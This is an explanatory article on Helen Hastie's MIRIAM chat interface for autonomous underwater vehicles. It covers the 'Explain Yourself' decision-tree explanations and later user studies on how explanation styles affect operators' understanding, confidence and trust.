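# MIRIAM and "Explain Yourself": Helen Hastie's work on underwater vehicles that explain their behaviour

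## What MIRIAM is and why it was built

MIRIAM is a chat interface for autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), uncrewed submersibles that carry out missions without continuous human control. The operator, who plans, launches and monitors a mission, types a question in plain English and reads the answer in a window beside the mission map. Later versions also accept and produce speech. Examples on the project's page include "What is the battery level?" and "Why is the vehicle not surveying Area1?" The name stands for Multimodal Intelligent inteRactIon for Autonomous systeMs, and the system is "multimodal" because it combines language with graphics. Helen Hastie's group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh built it with SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that makes software for marine robots. Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2017) described an early prototype in *MIRIAM* and took it to a conference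 in Glasgow that November.

### The people, the funders and the intended users

Hastie studies how people communicate with robots that work far away from them. Heriot-Watt made her a full professor while she held a fellowship on explainable AI and trust (Edinburgh Robotics, *Helen Hastie Promoted to Professor*). She has since moved to the University of Edinburgh, where she is Professor of Human-Robot Interaction and head of the School of Informatics, according to Edinburgh Robotics' *Prof. Helen Hastie*.

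Francisco Javier Chiyah Garcia, the first author of the 2018 workshop paper "Explain Yourself", was a software engineering student at Heriot-Watt who had worked at SeeByte for six months. Chiyah Garcia's 2019 seminar slides, *Explainable Autonomy through Natural Language*, list MIRIAM as the main contribution of that period. David Robb, also at Heriot-Watt, was first author of the papers on operators' situation awareness and on the sea trial. Pedro Patron and Atanas Laskov worked on MIRIAM at SeeByte, which began in a Heriot-Watt laboratory. The company therefore contributed to both the product and the papers that assess it.

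The work had three sources of funding. The Royal Academy of Engineering and the Leverhulme Trust jointly paid for Hastie's fellowship. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder, contributed through the ORCA Hub, a university consortium on offshore robotics. Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science and technology laboratory, contributed through a competition that offered up to £6 million across all its projects.

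The Defence and Security Accelerator's *Competition document* (2017) asked for humans and technology "to be effective parts of the same team", and MIRIAM's project page lists almost the same phrase among its objectives. One of the competition's three challenges listed known pitfalls of human-machine teaming, including lack of trust and unpredictable behaviour, and ruled out tools that need substantial training. Hastie's group had already been working on trust in AUVs for some years, so the brief suited it well.

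The main defence use the group had in mind was mine countermeasures, in which an AUV sweeps an area of seabed with sonar, then goes back to look closely at anything that might be a mine. Civilian surveys follow much the same pattern, and the group also expected AUVs to inspect the seabed around oil and gas platforms while their operators stayed safely on shore. All these users would already have SeeTrack, SeeByte's commercial map-and-table display, on screen. According to Marine Technology Reporter (2016), more than 20 navies had chosen it by then. MIRIAM adds a chat window to SeeTrack without moving the map.

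### What an operator on shore cannot know

Sound is the only practical means of signalling over long distances underwater, and it carries very little data. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes tests in a Scottish sea loch using modems with a maximum range of 3,500 metres and a top speed of 13.9 kilobits per second. At that speed, a one-megabyte image would take almost ten minutes to arrive. Contact also comes and goes with conditions in the water. The vehicle in those tests could stay out for 8 to 14 hours, so an operator could spend long periods unsure what it was doing.

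Nobody can steer a vehicle over a link like that, so the vehicle makes its own decisions using Neptune, SeeByte's autonomy software. The operator gives Neptune a set of objectives, such as an area to survey or an object to revisit ("reacquire"). Neptune plans a provisional route for each vehicle and draws it on the SeeTrack map. The operator accepts the division of objectives or moves some from one vehicle to another, then uploads the plan and launches the vehicles.

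After that, the plan may change because currents shift, a sonar contact adds a new objective, or a vehicle working on one objective declares a temporary exclusion zone around it. Any vehicle may respond by taking on a different objective from the one in the plan. SeeByte still states on its *Neptune* product page that the mission may diverge from the rehearsed route because of environmental conditions, vehicle faults or other unpredictable circumstances.

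On the operator's map, a vehicle that has sensibly reordered its tasks can look much like one that has gone wrong, and the data that would show which has happened may not get through. An anxious operator can always call the vehicle back. Hastie and colleagues argued in 2017 that an interface like MIRIAM would lead to fewer unnecessary aborts, though they gave no figure for how often operators abort without good reason. SeeByte also blamed limited communications for low confidence and "frequent mission aborts" in a later announcement carried by Marine Link, but it was presenting a remedy and gave no figures.

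### Three things explanations were meant to improve

The group's case for explanations rests on three terms from psychology and human-factors research.

*Situation awareness* is the most immediate of them. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) takes its definition from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divides it into perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. For an AUV operator, that could mean knowing the battery level, seeing that it is low for this stage of the mission, and judging whether the vehicle will still reach its recovery point.

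A *mental model* is a person's understanding of a system, and it lasts longer than one mission. It has a functional side (what the system does) and a structural side (how it works). For example, an operator may have functional knowledge from experience that the vehicle surfaces before a survey, but it takes structural knowledge to understand that it surfaces to get a satellite fix on its position, and under what conditions it will do so.

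In these studies, *trust* means a user's questionnaire rating of the system. The rating does not measure whether the user relies on the system at the right moments, which matters more for safety because an operator who trusts a failing vehicle will leave it in the water. Hastie's group recognised this distinction. *Trust Triggers for Multimodal Command and Control Interfaces* (Hastie, Liu and Patron, 2017) refers to an "appropriate" level of trust and reports that signs of trouble, such as anomalous sensor readings, changed people's ratings appropriately.

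*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) links trust, the operator's mental model and awareness of what is happening. People tend to trust a distant robot less than one beside them, and their mental model of a system affects whether and how they use it. An explanation should correct that model and so bring trust closer to what the vehicle deserves. It also tells the operator what is happening now. For example, an operator who learns that the vehicle has surfaced for a position fix has no reason to abort the mission.

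Some earlier evidence supported parts of this chain. In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami found that telling people why a system acted as it did raised both their understanding and their trust, although they did not study marine systems. Hastie, Liu and Patron had found a relationship between perceived trust in an AUV and the clarity of the user's mental model, but this did not show which produced the other. The last link, from better understanding to fewer aborts, was plausible but not established.

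### REGIME, the report writer that came first

MIRIAM grew out of an earlier system that could only write reports. *A Prototype for AUV Post-mission Debrief Generation from Metadata* (Wang and Hastie, 2015) describes a program that, after a mission, turned the vehicle's mission plan, navigation data and logs into a short written debrief. Layered rules labelled stretches of the track as straight lines or turns, grouped these into rows and circles, and then identified each whole manoeuvre as a "lawnmower" survey (up and down in parallel rows) or a reacquisition. The program aligned these events with the planned ones using the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which finds the best match between two sequences. Separate modules wrote sentences about what had gone to plan, what had not, and why a mission had ended early.

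One of the debriefs they printed described a real mission in which the vehicle made an unplanned lawnmower scan and several extra reacquisitions before a time-out ended the mission. This was useful to know, but a reader couldn't ask why the vehicle had done the extra work.

The prototype became REGIME (REport GeneratIon from MEtadata). In *Talking Autonomous Vehicles*, Hastie, Liu and colleagues extended it to write updates during a mission as well as reports afterwards. They scored event recognition by counting the events that the program substituted, missed or invented, dividing by the true number of events, and subtracting the result from one. On 215 real missions the score was 79.4%, up from about 74% for the prototype. REGIME identified every event correctly in 78.6% of those missions, so about one report in five was based on a faulty sequence of events. It scored 100% on another 28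 real missions, but this is weak evidence because the team had tuned the rules on those same missions. Simulated missions, some with shifting currents and uneven seabeds, were a better test. REGIME identified every event correctly in 95% of them, or 84% once the team added exclusion zones, which they had not designed the rules to handle. All these figures are for reports written after the mission, with complete data.

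The team also asked people in different jobs what they wanted to read. Operations managers wanted a brief account of everything, maintenance crews wanted to know what had gone wrong, and the scientists who processed the results wanted to know whether the data were valid. REGIME therefore let each user choose the contents of a report. Users in a small usability study rated the reports well, but some wanted to know where the information came from. For future work, Hastie and colleagues proposed a system that users could question by text, chat or voice.

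### How MIRIAM answers a question

The 2017 version of MIRIAM collected the mission plan, REGIME's reports and Neptune's status data in a database for the chat program to search. The status data came through Neptune's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs request data from it. At the Glasgow demonstration, the chat ran alongside a video of a simulated mission, as there was no live connection yet. By the following year, MIRIAM was polling Neptune, or repeatedly requesting new data from it, and the sea trial then tried this with a real vehicle.

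Suppose an operator types "Where is Vehicle0?", one of the group's own examples. By then the polling has already filled the database with whatever the vehicle has reported. Three components deal with the question, as Robb and colleagues describe them in *Keep Me in the Loop*:

1. A rule-based parser works out what the operator wants. It finds a request for a location and matches "Vehicle0" to a name in the current mission plan, so nobody has to program vehicle names in beforehand. The output is a logical form, a compact statement of the request that a computer can act on.
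2. An interaction manager, also a set of rules, decides what kind of reply is due. If the request is unclear, it can ask for clarification. Here it looks up the vehicle's position in the database.
3. A language generator puts the result into a ready-made sentence with gaps for the details. For a question about power, the result might read "The battery level is 62 percent".

The operator then types "What is its estimated time to completion?" The parser keeps track of the conversation, so it takes "its" to mean Vehicle0. The request then goes through the same three steps, with a different item to look up. The parser can also complete a partial question. If the operator has just asked about Vehicle0's battery level, "What about vehicle1?" gets the battery level of Vehicle1.

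MIRIAM is an unusual chatbot for its time because the facts in its database change during the conversation. Robb and colleagues compare it with programs that recommend restaurants from a list that someone might update once a week. Because MIRIAM relies on the database, its answer about Vehicle0's position can be no more recent than the last message that got through the water.

Going through Neptune's API also lets MIRIAM work, in principle, with any vehicle that runs Neptune, whoever made it. WITAS, an earlier dialogue system for uncrewed aircraft, was closely tied to one system because its dialogue manager had the aircraft's plan built in. But WITAS let its users give the aircraft instructions, while the 2018 version of MIRIAM only supplied information. Operators still used SeeTrack to start or abort a mission.

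MIRIAM also sends unprompted messages. In a sample conversation from the same paper, it reports that the vehicle is heading to a survey area, then that it has arrived, and later that the battery has fallen below 50%. The operator responds by asking for a reminder to have maintenance check the battery. Critical alerts stay pinned in the window while the rest of the chat scrolls. Before MIRIAM existed, Hastie had pointed out in *Challenges of Military Applications for Data-to-Text Generation* that alerts may keep the operator informed but also interrupt, and that too many add to the workload they are supposed to reduce.

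### Why the sentences are fixed

MIRIAM used ready-made sentences, although by 2018 programs could already learn from examples how to phrase a fact and could vary the phrasing. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) explain in *Explainable Autonomy* that their customers, who included the military and technicians in the energy industry, did not want this variation. These people work to standard operating procedures with a set vocabulary, and might reasonably wonder whether a differently worded message meant a different fault. The funders also wanted standardised wording that fitted such procedures, and Robb and colleagues give this as their reason for building the whole system on rules.

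A lack of data may have been another obstacle. Hastie had noted in the same paper on military applications that most missions are classified, which leaves few examples for machine learning. But a rule-based parser can process only the wordings its programmers have provided for, so an operator who phrases a question some other way may get no useful answer.

The 2017 prototype answered only questions of fact, for which rules and templates were enough. Explanations of the vehicle's reasoning were listed as future work. A record of positions, battery levels and completed objectives does not contain the reasons for a vehicle's behaviour, so for "Explain Yourself" the group got those reasons from a human expert.

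## How "Explain Yourself" answers why and why-not questions

*Explain Yourself* is a two-page paper that Chiyah Garcia and colleagues presented in March 2018 at the Explainable Robotic Systems workshop, held in Chicago alongside the ACM conference on human-robot interaction. It covers two kinds of question that the 2017 prototype could not answer. "Why" questions ask why the vehicle is doing something. "Why not" questions ask about something the operator expected but has not seen, so the answer has to refer to the rules the vehicle works under.

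The study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami gave the group a reason to offer both "why" and "why not" explanations. Both had improved people's understanding, although "why not" explanations did not raise trust. In Chiyah Garcia's slides, "why" answers support the functional side of a mental model and "why not" answers support the structural side.

### From an expert's commentary to a decision tree

To collect the reasons, the group asked an expert to watch videos of missions in SeeTrack and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud, which they call the speak-aloud method. They then turned the expert's account into a decision tree, their "interpretable model of autonomy".

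Each part of the tree starts with an event as the operator would see it, such as the vehicle spiralling up. The expert's reasons for the event are listed below it and become more specific further down. One reason for spiralling up is to get a GPS fix, and the reason below that is to improve the data from a survey that is about to start. "Explain Yourself" does not report how many missions the expert watched, or how the spoken commentary was turned into branches.

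When an operator asks a "why" question, MIRIAM finds the event in the tree and checks the reasons beneath it against the vehicle's current status and the mission history. It works out which reasons are possible and how probable each one is, then puts them into sentence templates like those it uses for factual questions. It labels each reason as high confidence if its probability is above 80%, medium if it is 40% to 80%, and low if it is below 40%.

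The paper gives no formula for these probabilities. *Explainable Autonomy*, the longer paper that followed in November, adds only that the confidence value depends on the information available at that point in the mission and that the expert helped set the cut-offs. Readers therefore can't recalculate the figures from either paper. Neither paper checks whether the labels are accurate, for instance by counting how often a high-confidence reason was correct.

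### Two conversations about a GPS fix

An AUV has to surface for a GPS fix, but it may also climb just to reach a preset safe depth. At first, the two climbs can look the same on the map.

In one of the conversations printed in *Explain Yourself*, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, a GPS fix or a move to the safe depth of 5 metres, each with medium confidence. When the operator later asks it to confirm, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. The operator then asks why the vehicle is doing a fix. MIRIAM replies, with only medium confidence, that a fix at the start of the survey will improve the quality of the data. It can therefore have more confidence in what the vehicle is doing than in why.

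The data changed between the two questions while the tree stayed the same. In a fuller version of the exchange in *Explainable Autonomy*, MIRIAM announces between the questions that the vehicle has reached the survey area. *Explainable Autonomy* does not show the calculation, but the start of a survey is when the expert would expect a fix. Answering this way suits an underwater link because MIRIAM can give a provisional answer and improve it when more data get through. It also gives the operator more to read, and the group later tested how many reasons to include and in how much detail.

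In the "why not" example, an operator notices in SeeTrack that the vehicle has not done a GPS fix for some time. This could be a concern because an AUV's estimate of its position usually gets worse between fixes. MIRIAM reports that the vehicle is heading to an objective called Point0 and is about 15 minutes away. When the operator asks why it is not doing a fix, MIRIAM replies with high confidence that the vehicle is not allowed to do fixes during this transit. The operator learns that the missing fix is normal, but not why the rule exists or when the next fix will happen.

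### The case for asking an expert

The method is attractive mainly because it needs no access to the autonomy software. The expert explains what the vehicle does, whatever program controls it, and Chiyah Garcia and colleagues argue that this would work for complex neural networks as well as sets of rules. The tree also leaves out the software's low-level design, which keeps the answers in the broad terms operators use.

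"Explain Yourself" also argues that explanations based on the expert's account should fit the operators' mental models, because an AUV expert can come from the same pool of people as the operators. With other robots, such as those that help in the home, the people who understand how the robot plans may think about it very differently from the people who use it. Hastie and her colleagues also expected the explanations to make the vehicle more transparent and to help with training.

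These were all predictions, and *Explain Yourself* reports no participants or measurements. By October, Hastie and colleagues had stated as fact, in the abstract of a demonstration paper, that the explanations "help improve the operator's mental model". The evidence for that claim is a questionnaire study the group published the following month.

MIRIAM could express uncertainty with phrases such as "it is likely", as weather reports often do. But informal feedback from users, the only user reaction in the workshop paper, suggested that this wording might reduce their confidence in the system, which could make it unsuitable for high-risk work. The printed examples instead put the confidence level in brackets after each reason. The paper does not give the number of users asked. Lower confidence may not be a bad thing, because an operator ought to be unsure when MIRIAM's confidence level is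 low.

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and Hastie still listed the handling and presentation of uncertainty as future work in their abstract for a German seminar in January 2019. The abstract appears in the seminar's report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019).

### Plausible explanations can be wrong

An explanation can fit the operator's mental model and still be wrong about the vehicle. The tree records an expert's account of the vehicle's behaviour, and the method does not compare that account with the computation Neptune uses to select the behaviour.

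Researchers who work on language software describe this distinction as one between *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the way the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a program that learns from explanations written by people is likely to produce convincing explanations, but they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. They argue that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

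If a vehicle climbs for a reason that never came up in the expert's videos, the tree has no branch for it. MIRIAM can use mission data to rule out reasons that do not fit, but it cannot add a new one, so it might still give a GPS fix as the reason, perhaps with high confidence. If the real cause were a fault, the operator could believe this explanation and leave a failing vehicle in the water.

*Explain Yourself* compares its method with one whose inventors openly accepted this risk. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game *Frogger*, collecting 225 moves paired with explanations. They used these to write a grammar that could generate similar sentences, then trained a neural network on its output to explain a game-playing program's moves. Across three versions of the game, the network's sentences matched the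 right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time. This score measures agreement with a grammar based on what human players said, not whether the program moved for those reasons. Ehsan and colleagues said that their explanations need not reflect the true decision process. They added that users who need more accuracy may need other explanations as well, which presumably applies to a navy looking for mines.

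MIRIAM's method has some advantages over this. Its expert commented on the vehicle's own behaviour, and its answers depend on data from the mission in progress. SeeByte also writes Neptune and can inspect it, so the company could have replayed recorded missions and compared the tree's reasons with the conditions that actually triggered each behaviour. Neither of the 2018 papers on explanations reports such a comparison. Large language models are a much harder case because nobody can observe their decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

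Hastie later helped to write a definition of transparency, given in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft standard for autonomous systems. The definition requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and meaningful to the person receiving it. The information may come from a system's designers as well as from the system itself, so an expert's account could qualify. But "honest" rules out anything false, even if it is well meant, so the expert's tree meets the definition only if the expert has identified the causes correctly.

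Even an accurate tree goes out of date, because companies keep adding behaviours to their autonomy software for new customers, and each addition may mean another session with the expert. In 2019, Chiyah Garcia listed the manual process and the difficulty of scaling it up as disadvantages, along with the risk that an expert may find machine-learning systems hard to explain. This last problem weakens the claim that the method would work for any kind of autonomy, since the method needs a person who understands what a neural network is doing, even though it does not need access to the network's workings.

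### Learning the tree from the vehicle's data

The same partnership later tried to fix these problems. Konstantinos Gavriilidis, a PhD student under Hastie at Heriot-Watt, worked with Andrea Munafo of SeeByte and others. The project included a six-month internship at SeeByte, according to the Scottish Research Partnership in Engineering's page *Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain*.

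Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues (2021) first tried working directly from the software that plans the mission. In *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, they built a program for an inspection AUV that reads the planner's files and turns each action into a sentence. If an action fails, the program can report the error and describe the new plan. Its descriptions stay close to the software, but it needs access to the planner's files, which the speak-aloud method did not.

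Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, returned to a decision tree, but had a program learn it from data. The program records what the vehicle is doing and its state, including its battery, location, speed and objectives, and learns which conditions go with which behaviour. The path through the tree gives the reason for the behaviour. For example, if the path passes through "Was an obstacle found?" and ends at obstacle avoidance, the explanation is that the vehicle is avoiding an obstacle it has found. The team tested this with Neptune in simulation and reported that the trees captured the main decisions correctly, but gave no figures.

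In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) trained a surrogate model, a simpler model that predicts what the vehicle's real autonomy software will do. They still began by interviewing an expert from SeeByte, who helped them decide what to record and which explanations to offer. They then collected 5,056 instances from ten simulated missions. Each instance paired five facts about the mission, such as the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle, with one of six behaviours.

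A decision tree predicted the behaviour correctly 89.8% of the time, and a small neural network did so 89.9% of the time. Because the difference was so small, "Explain Yourself" uses the tree, which people can read. The missions lasted 22.5 minutes on average, with one instance every few seconds. Instances so close together are often nearly identical, so the 5,056 instances are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be.

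In a trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, accuracy rose to 99% on 1,331 instances. SRPe notes that the trial used only a subset of the simulated objectives. The trial left out holding position, for example, which the tree had sometimes confused with other behaviours in simulation, so the higher accuracy does not show that real missions are easier to explain than simulated ones. Surface vehicles can also communicate by radio, so the trial did not test the surrogate with the patchy data that arrive from an AUV.

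The learned tree partly addresses the faithfulness objection, because researchers can measure how often it matches the vehicle's behaviour. It is also easier to keep up to date, because developers can run new simulations and retrain it when the software changes. Retraining took about 25 seconds in the 2023 tests. Operators could also ask "what if" questions by changing one fact and seeing which behaviour the tree predicts.

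But a model can predict the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Gavriilidis and colleagues could find the reason for a prediction by reading the conditions along its path through the tree. They also calculated Shapley values, which estimate how much each fact contributed to the prediction. The two methods sometimes gave different results. In one example, the tree relied on three facts, but the Shapley values attributed the prediction entirely to the current objective.

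That example is also the false explanation that "Explain Yourself" reports. The vehicle had already started a survey, but the recorded type of progress led the surrogate to predict the wrong behaviour, and the program then produced a fluent explanation for it. "Explain Yourself" suggests that errors like this may have arisen because the data left out some of the software's internal state. An expert who does not know about a condition leaves the same kind of gap.

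Gavriilidis and colleagues had by then evaluated the explanations only informally, leaving a formal user study for later. Their accuracy figures therefore do not show whether operators would understand the vehicle any better. In the thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, Gavriilidis later tested which styles of explanation users preferred and which most improved their situation awareness.

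## What the studies found about mental models and trust

In 2017, before MIRIAM could explain anything, Hastie's group asked people who worked with AUVs how well they understood the vehicle and how much they trusted it. The group used similar questions for MIRIAM's explanations in 2018. In 2023, it compared people's understanding with the right answer and found that one kind of explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

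### Early studies with words and maps

Hastie and colleagues tested REGIME, the report-writing system that came before MIRIAM, with 15 software engineers and operators from the AUV field. One group saw only the sentences REGIME produced during a mission. The other group also saw the vehicle's path and estimated position on a map. Both groups then rated eight statements about trust, understanding and usability on a five-point scale.

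The most common rating for trust was 4 in both groups. For understanding what the vehicle was doing, it was 5 with the map and 4 without. The team took this as a sign that operators need both words and pictures, but noted that there were too few data points for statistical analysis. Nobody saw the map without the sentences, so the study could not show what REGIME added to the display operators already had. The group's 2018 study of situation awareness did make that comparison, with MIRIAM. Participants also rated whether they would feel confident using the reports to decide whether to abort a mission, the decision these systems were meant to improve, but that rating does not measure whether they would decide correctly.

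*Trust Triggers* also compared language alone with language plus a visual display, and users again had a clearer mental model with the display. All three of its authors had worked on the REGIME paper, which came out the same year, so the two results may not be independent. Hastie and colleagues also saw trust change after anomalous sensor readings. This finding is more useful, because a trust rating that responds to signs of trouble helps an operator more than one that is always high.

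### How many reasons, and how much detail?

MIRIAM's decision tree often contains more than an operator has time to read. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues therefore tested how much of it to show. They varied *completeness*, which is how many of the possible reasons an explanation gives, and *soundness*, which is how much of the underlying detail it gives about each reason. Both terms come from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study of a music recommender by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013).

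The difference is easiest to see in the paper's own example, in which an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM could answer in three ways:

- **Several detailed reasons** (high soundness, high completeness). The vehicle is doing a GPS fix for the start of Survey0, so that it collects better data, or it is moving to its safe depth of 5 metres.
- **One detailed reason** (high soundness, low completeness). The vehicle is doing a GPS fix for the start of Survey0, so that it collects better data.
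- **Several brief reasons** (low soundness, high completeness). The vehicle is doing a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth.

Each reason has a medium confidence label. The brief reasons come from the top layer of the tree and the detailed ones from the ends of its branches. "Several" means only two in this example, so the answers differ by a few words or one extra line. The team did not test giving only one brief reason because they thought it would leave out too much to be useful.

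The 21 participants worked on AUV software in industry or academia, and included operators, developers and engineers. Eighteen were men. They took part online for a chance to win one of three £20 vouchers. Seven people saw each style of answer. They already rated their understanding of how AUVs work highly, at an average of 6.2 out of 7.

All participants watched three videos of a mission in SeeTrack, with a recorded chat beside the map. In the first two videos, the operator asked why the vehicle was spiralling, and in the third, why it was not doing an objective called Target0. After each video, they rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanations had helped them understand how AUVs work (the structural side of a mental model) and what the AUVs were doing (the functional side). They also rated their satisfaction and whether the explanations were worth reading. They filled in a trust questionnaire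 once, at the end.

| Style of answer | How AUVs work | What they were doing | Average of the two | Worth reading | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 72% |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.05 | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.76 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 4.81 | 5.19 | 5.00 | 5.62 | 68% |

Explanations with several brief reasons scored significantly higher than either of the other two styles on all three measures of understanding. The gap between several detailed reasons and one detailed reason was not quite significant. The styles did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or whether the explanations were worth reading. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues concluded that it is best to give multiple reasons in few words.

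They suggested that the extra detail was redundant for people who already knew so much, and might have frustrated them. An AUV engineer probably does not need to be told that a position fix improves survey data. This explanation is plausible, but the study had no beginners for comparison.

### When the most likely reason changes

In the second video, MIRIAM has more data when the operator repeats the question, and a different reason is now the most likely. Participants who had seen several reasons could recognise the new answer as one of the earlier possibilities. The system seemed to be "changing its mind" to those who had seen only one reason, because they had no way of knowing that the second had already been a possibility.

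MIRIAM selects a single reason by its confidence value and breaks ties using an order recommended by the expert, so a reason it leaves out may be just as likely as the one it gives. An operator who sees only "GPS fix (medium confidence)" knows that the answer is uncertain but not what else might be happening.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues reported that, for ratings of what the vehicle was doing, the change had the biggest effect on the group that saw one reason. They thought the change might also explain that group's lower trust. But they measured trust only after the third video, so they could not tell whether it had fallen after the second.

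One result favoured giving a single reason, as that group's ratings for understanding how AUVs work rose during the experiment and were the highest of the three groups by the end. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggested that giving one reason at a time might suit less urgent work. However, everyone saw the videos in the same order and only the last video had a "why not" question, so the type of question may have caused the rise.

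### Problems with the 2018 results

The main weakness is that nobody tested what the participants understood. A "mental model score" of 5.86 means that participants tended to agree that the explanations had helped them, but someone could agree and still be wrong about why the vehicle was climbing.

The study also had no group that saw the missions without explanations. In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) wrote cautiously that explanations had "marginally improved" operators' mental models. Even this is hard to establish from the 2018 data. Participants rated how well they understood AUVs in general before the videos and how much the explanations had helped afterwards, so the difference between the two ratings would not measure improvement. The 2020 paper acknowledges that estimating someone's mental model is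 very difficult, even between humans.

Another problem is that the significance tests seem to be based on several ratings from each person. Each person rated three videos, and the published averages for each style combine 21 ratings from seven people. The test statistic for the average understanding score is 17.8, about the maximum for three groups of seven with one score per person. A value that high would require almost no overlap between the groups, but the two lower-scoring groups did not differ significantly from each other.

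Someone who gives generous ratings will probably do so after every video, so 63 ratings from 21 people contain less information than 63 ratings from different people. Treating them as equivalent makes chance differences look significant too often. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues corrected for comparing three pairs of styles, but they describe no correction for repeated ratings by the same person. They also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance and are normally reserved for a direction predicted in advance, but they report no such prediction.

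Explanations that give several brief reasons may still be the best choice for experts, as these explanations scored highest on average on every measure except trust. But with seven people per group, a few unusually generous participants could have produced much of the difference.

### Full detail worked better for a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues had tested understanding more directly. They gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight song recommendations each, along with paper sheets explaining how the program had chosen them. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had recommended it. The team counted the correct statements each person made, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4.

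People who received the most complete and detailed explanations got three of the top four scores for understanding, and they trusted the explanations most. The group with complete but simplified explanations came second for understanding and rated the benefits highest relative to the effort, but it also gave the three lowest trust ratings. Detailed explanations that left out parts of the system led to some of the worst scores. These groups had only four or five people each, even fewer than MIRIAM's, and the team ran no statistical tests.

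In both studies, incomplete explanations went with poor understanding, and people thought complete but simpler explanations were the most worthwhile. Fully detailed explanations received the highest trust ratings in both, although the differences in the MIRIAM study could easily be due to chance. The results differ on whether more detail helps people understand.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues attributed this to their participants' expertise. The two teams also measured understanding differently. One asked people whether they understood, and the other checked what they said. A third possible reason is that the meaning of "soundness" had changed. Kulesza and colleagues defined it as how truthful each part of an explanation is. Their recommender combined 100 decision trees, but the least sound explanation presented its choice as depending on a single feature of the song. One participant couldn't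 understand why the explanations were always about loudness and nothing else.

MIRIAM's brief answers left out detail without misrepresenting the system. "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" is just as true as the longer version. The 2018 study therefore supports giving experts short answers, but not simplified answers that mislead them about how the vehicle works.

### A test with right and wrong answers

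Hastie's group took a more direct approach in 2023, using styles of explanation from earlier work on household robots. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed non-experts a simulated robot that failed while moving objects around a kitchen. People were best at identifying the problem and a solution when the explanation included the robot's recent actions and the context of the failure, such as an object hidden from view.

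In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023), Robb, Liu and Hastie adapted these styles for a mobile inspection robot working far from its operator. The robot was simulated and the team wrote its explanations by hand, so the study did not test MIRIAM itself. They recruited members of the public through an online platform and analysed 238 sets of responses.

Each participant watched seven videos, two of successful missions for practice and five of failures. After each video, they chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and did both again, so the researchers could measure how much the explanation changed each person's accuracy and confidence. Participants completed a trust questionnaire at the end.

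Each person saw only one of five styles of explanation. The table shows the explanation given in each style when the robot had a low battery, and compares the results with those of the control group, whose explanations only restated the robot's goal.

| Style | Explanation of the low-battery failure | Accuracy | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Its goal was to move from A to B | – | – | – |
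| Action | It could not follow its planned path | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Action and history | It set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |
| Context | It could not reach its destination because it was low on power | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Context and history | It set off, then slowed to a stop because it was low on power | Higher | Higher | Higher |

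Both styles that included context led to significantly better accuracy than any of the three that did not. Adding history to the context raised trust above the control group's level, but Robb and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy over context alone.

Worryingly, people who read explanations that gave action and history without context became significantly more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy fell slightly, though the drop could have been due to chance. Robb and colleagues call this misplaced confidence and warn that it could have serious consequences in the real world. In the low-battery example, the explanation mostly repeats what the participant has just watched. It reads like an account of the failure but does not give the cause, and people may have taken it as confirmation of whatever they already thought.

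This study provides much stronger evidence than the 2018 one, with over ten times as many people and an objective measure. But its test of understanding was fairly easy, because an explanation that includes "low on power" practically gives away the answer to a multiple-choice question about what went wrong. The study shows that people learn the cause of a failure when they are told it, but not whether they could then predict what the robot would do next. All the explanations were also consistent with the real failure, so the study could not show whether people would notice a plausible explanation that was wrong.

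How much to tell an operator is still unsettled. Robb and colleagues note that their participants were lay people and that experts might find the longest explanations too wordy, as the 2018 study suggested. The context-only style may be a reasonable compromise, since it was shorter and still improved accuracy, but the team did not test it on experts.

### Confidence and trust are poor substitutes for understanding

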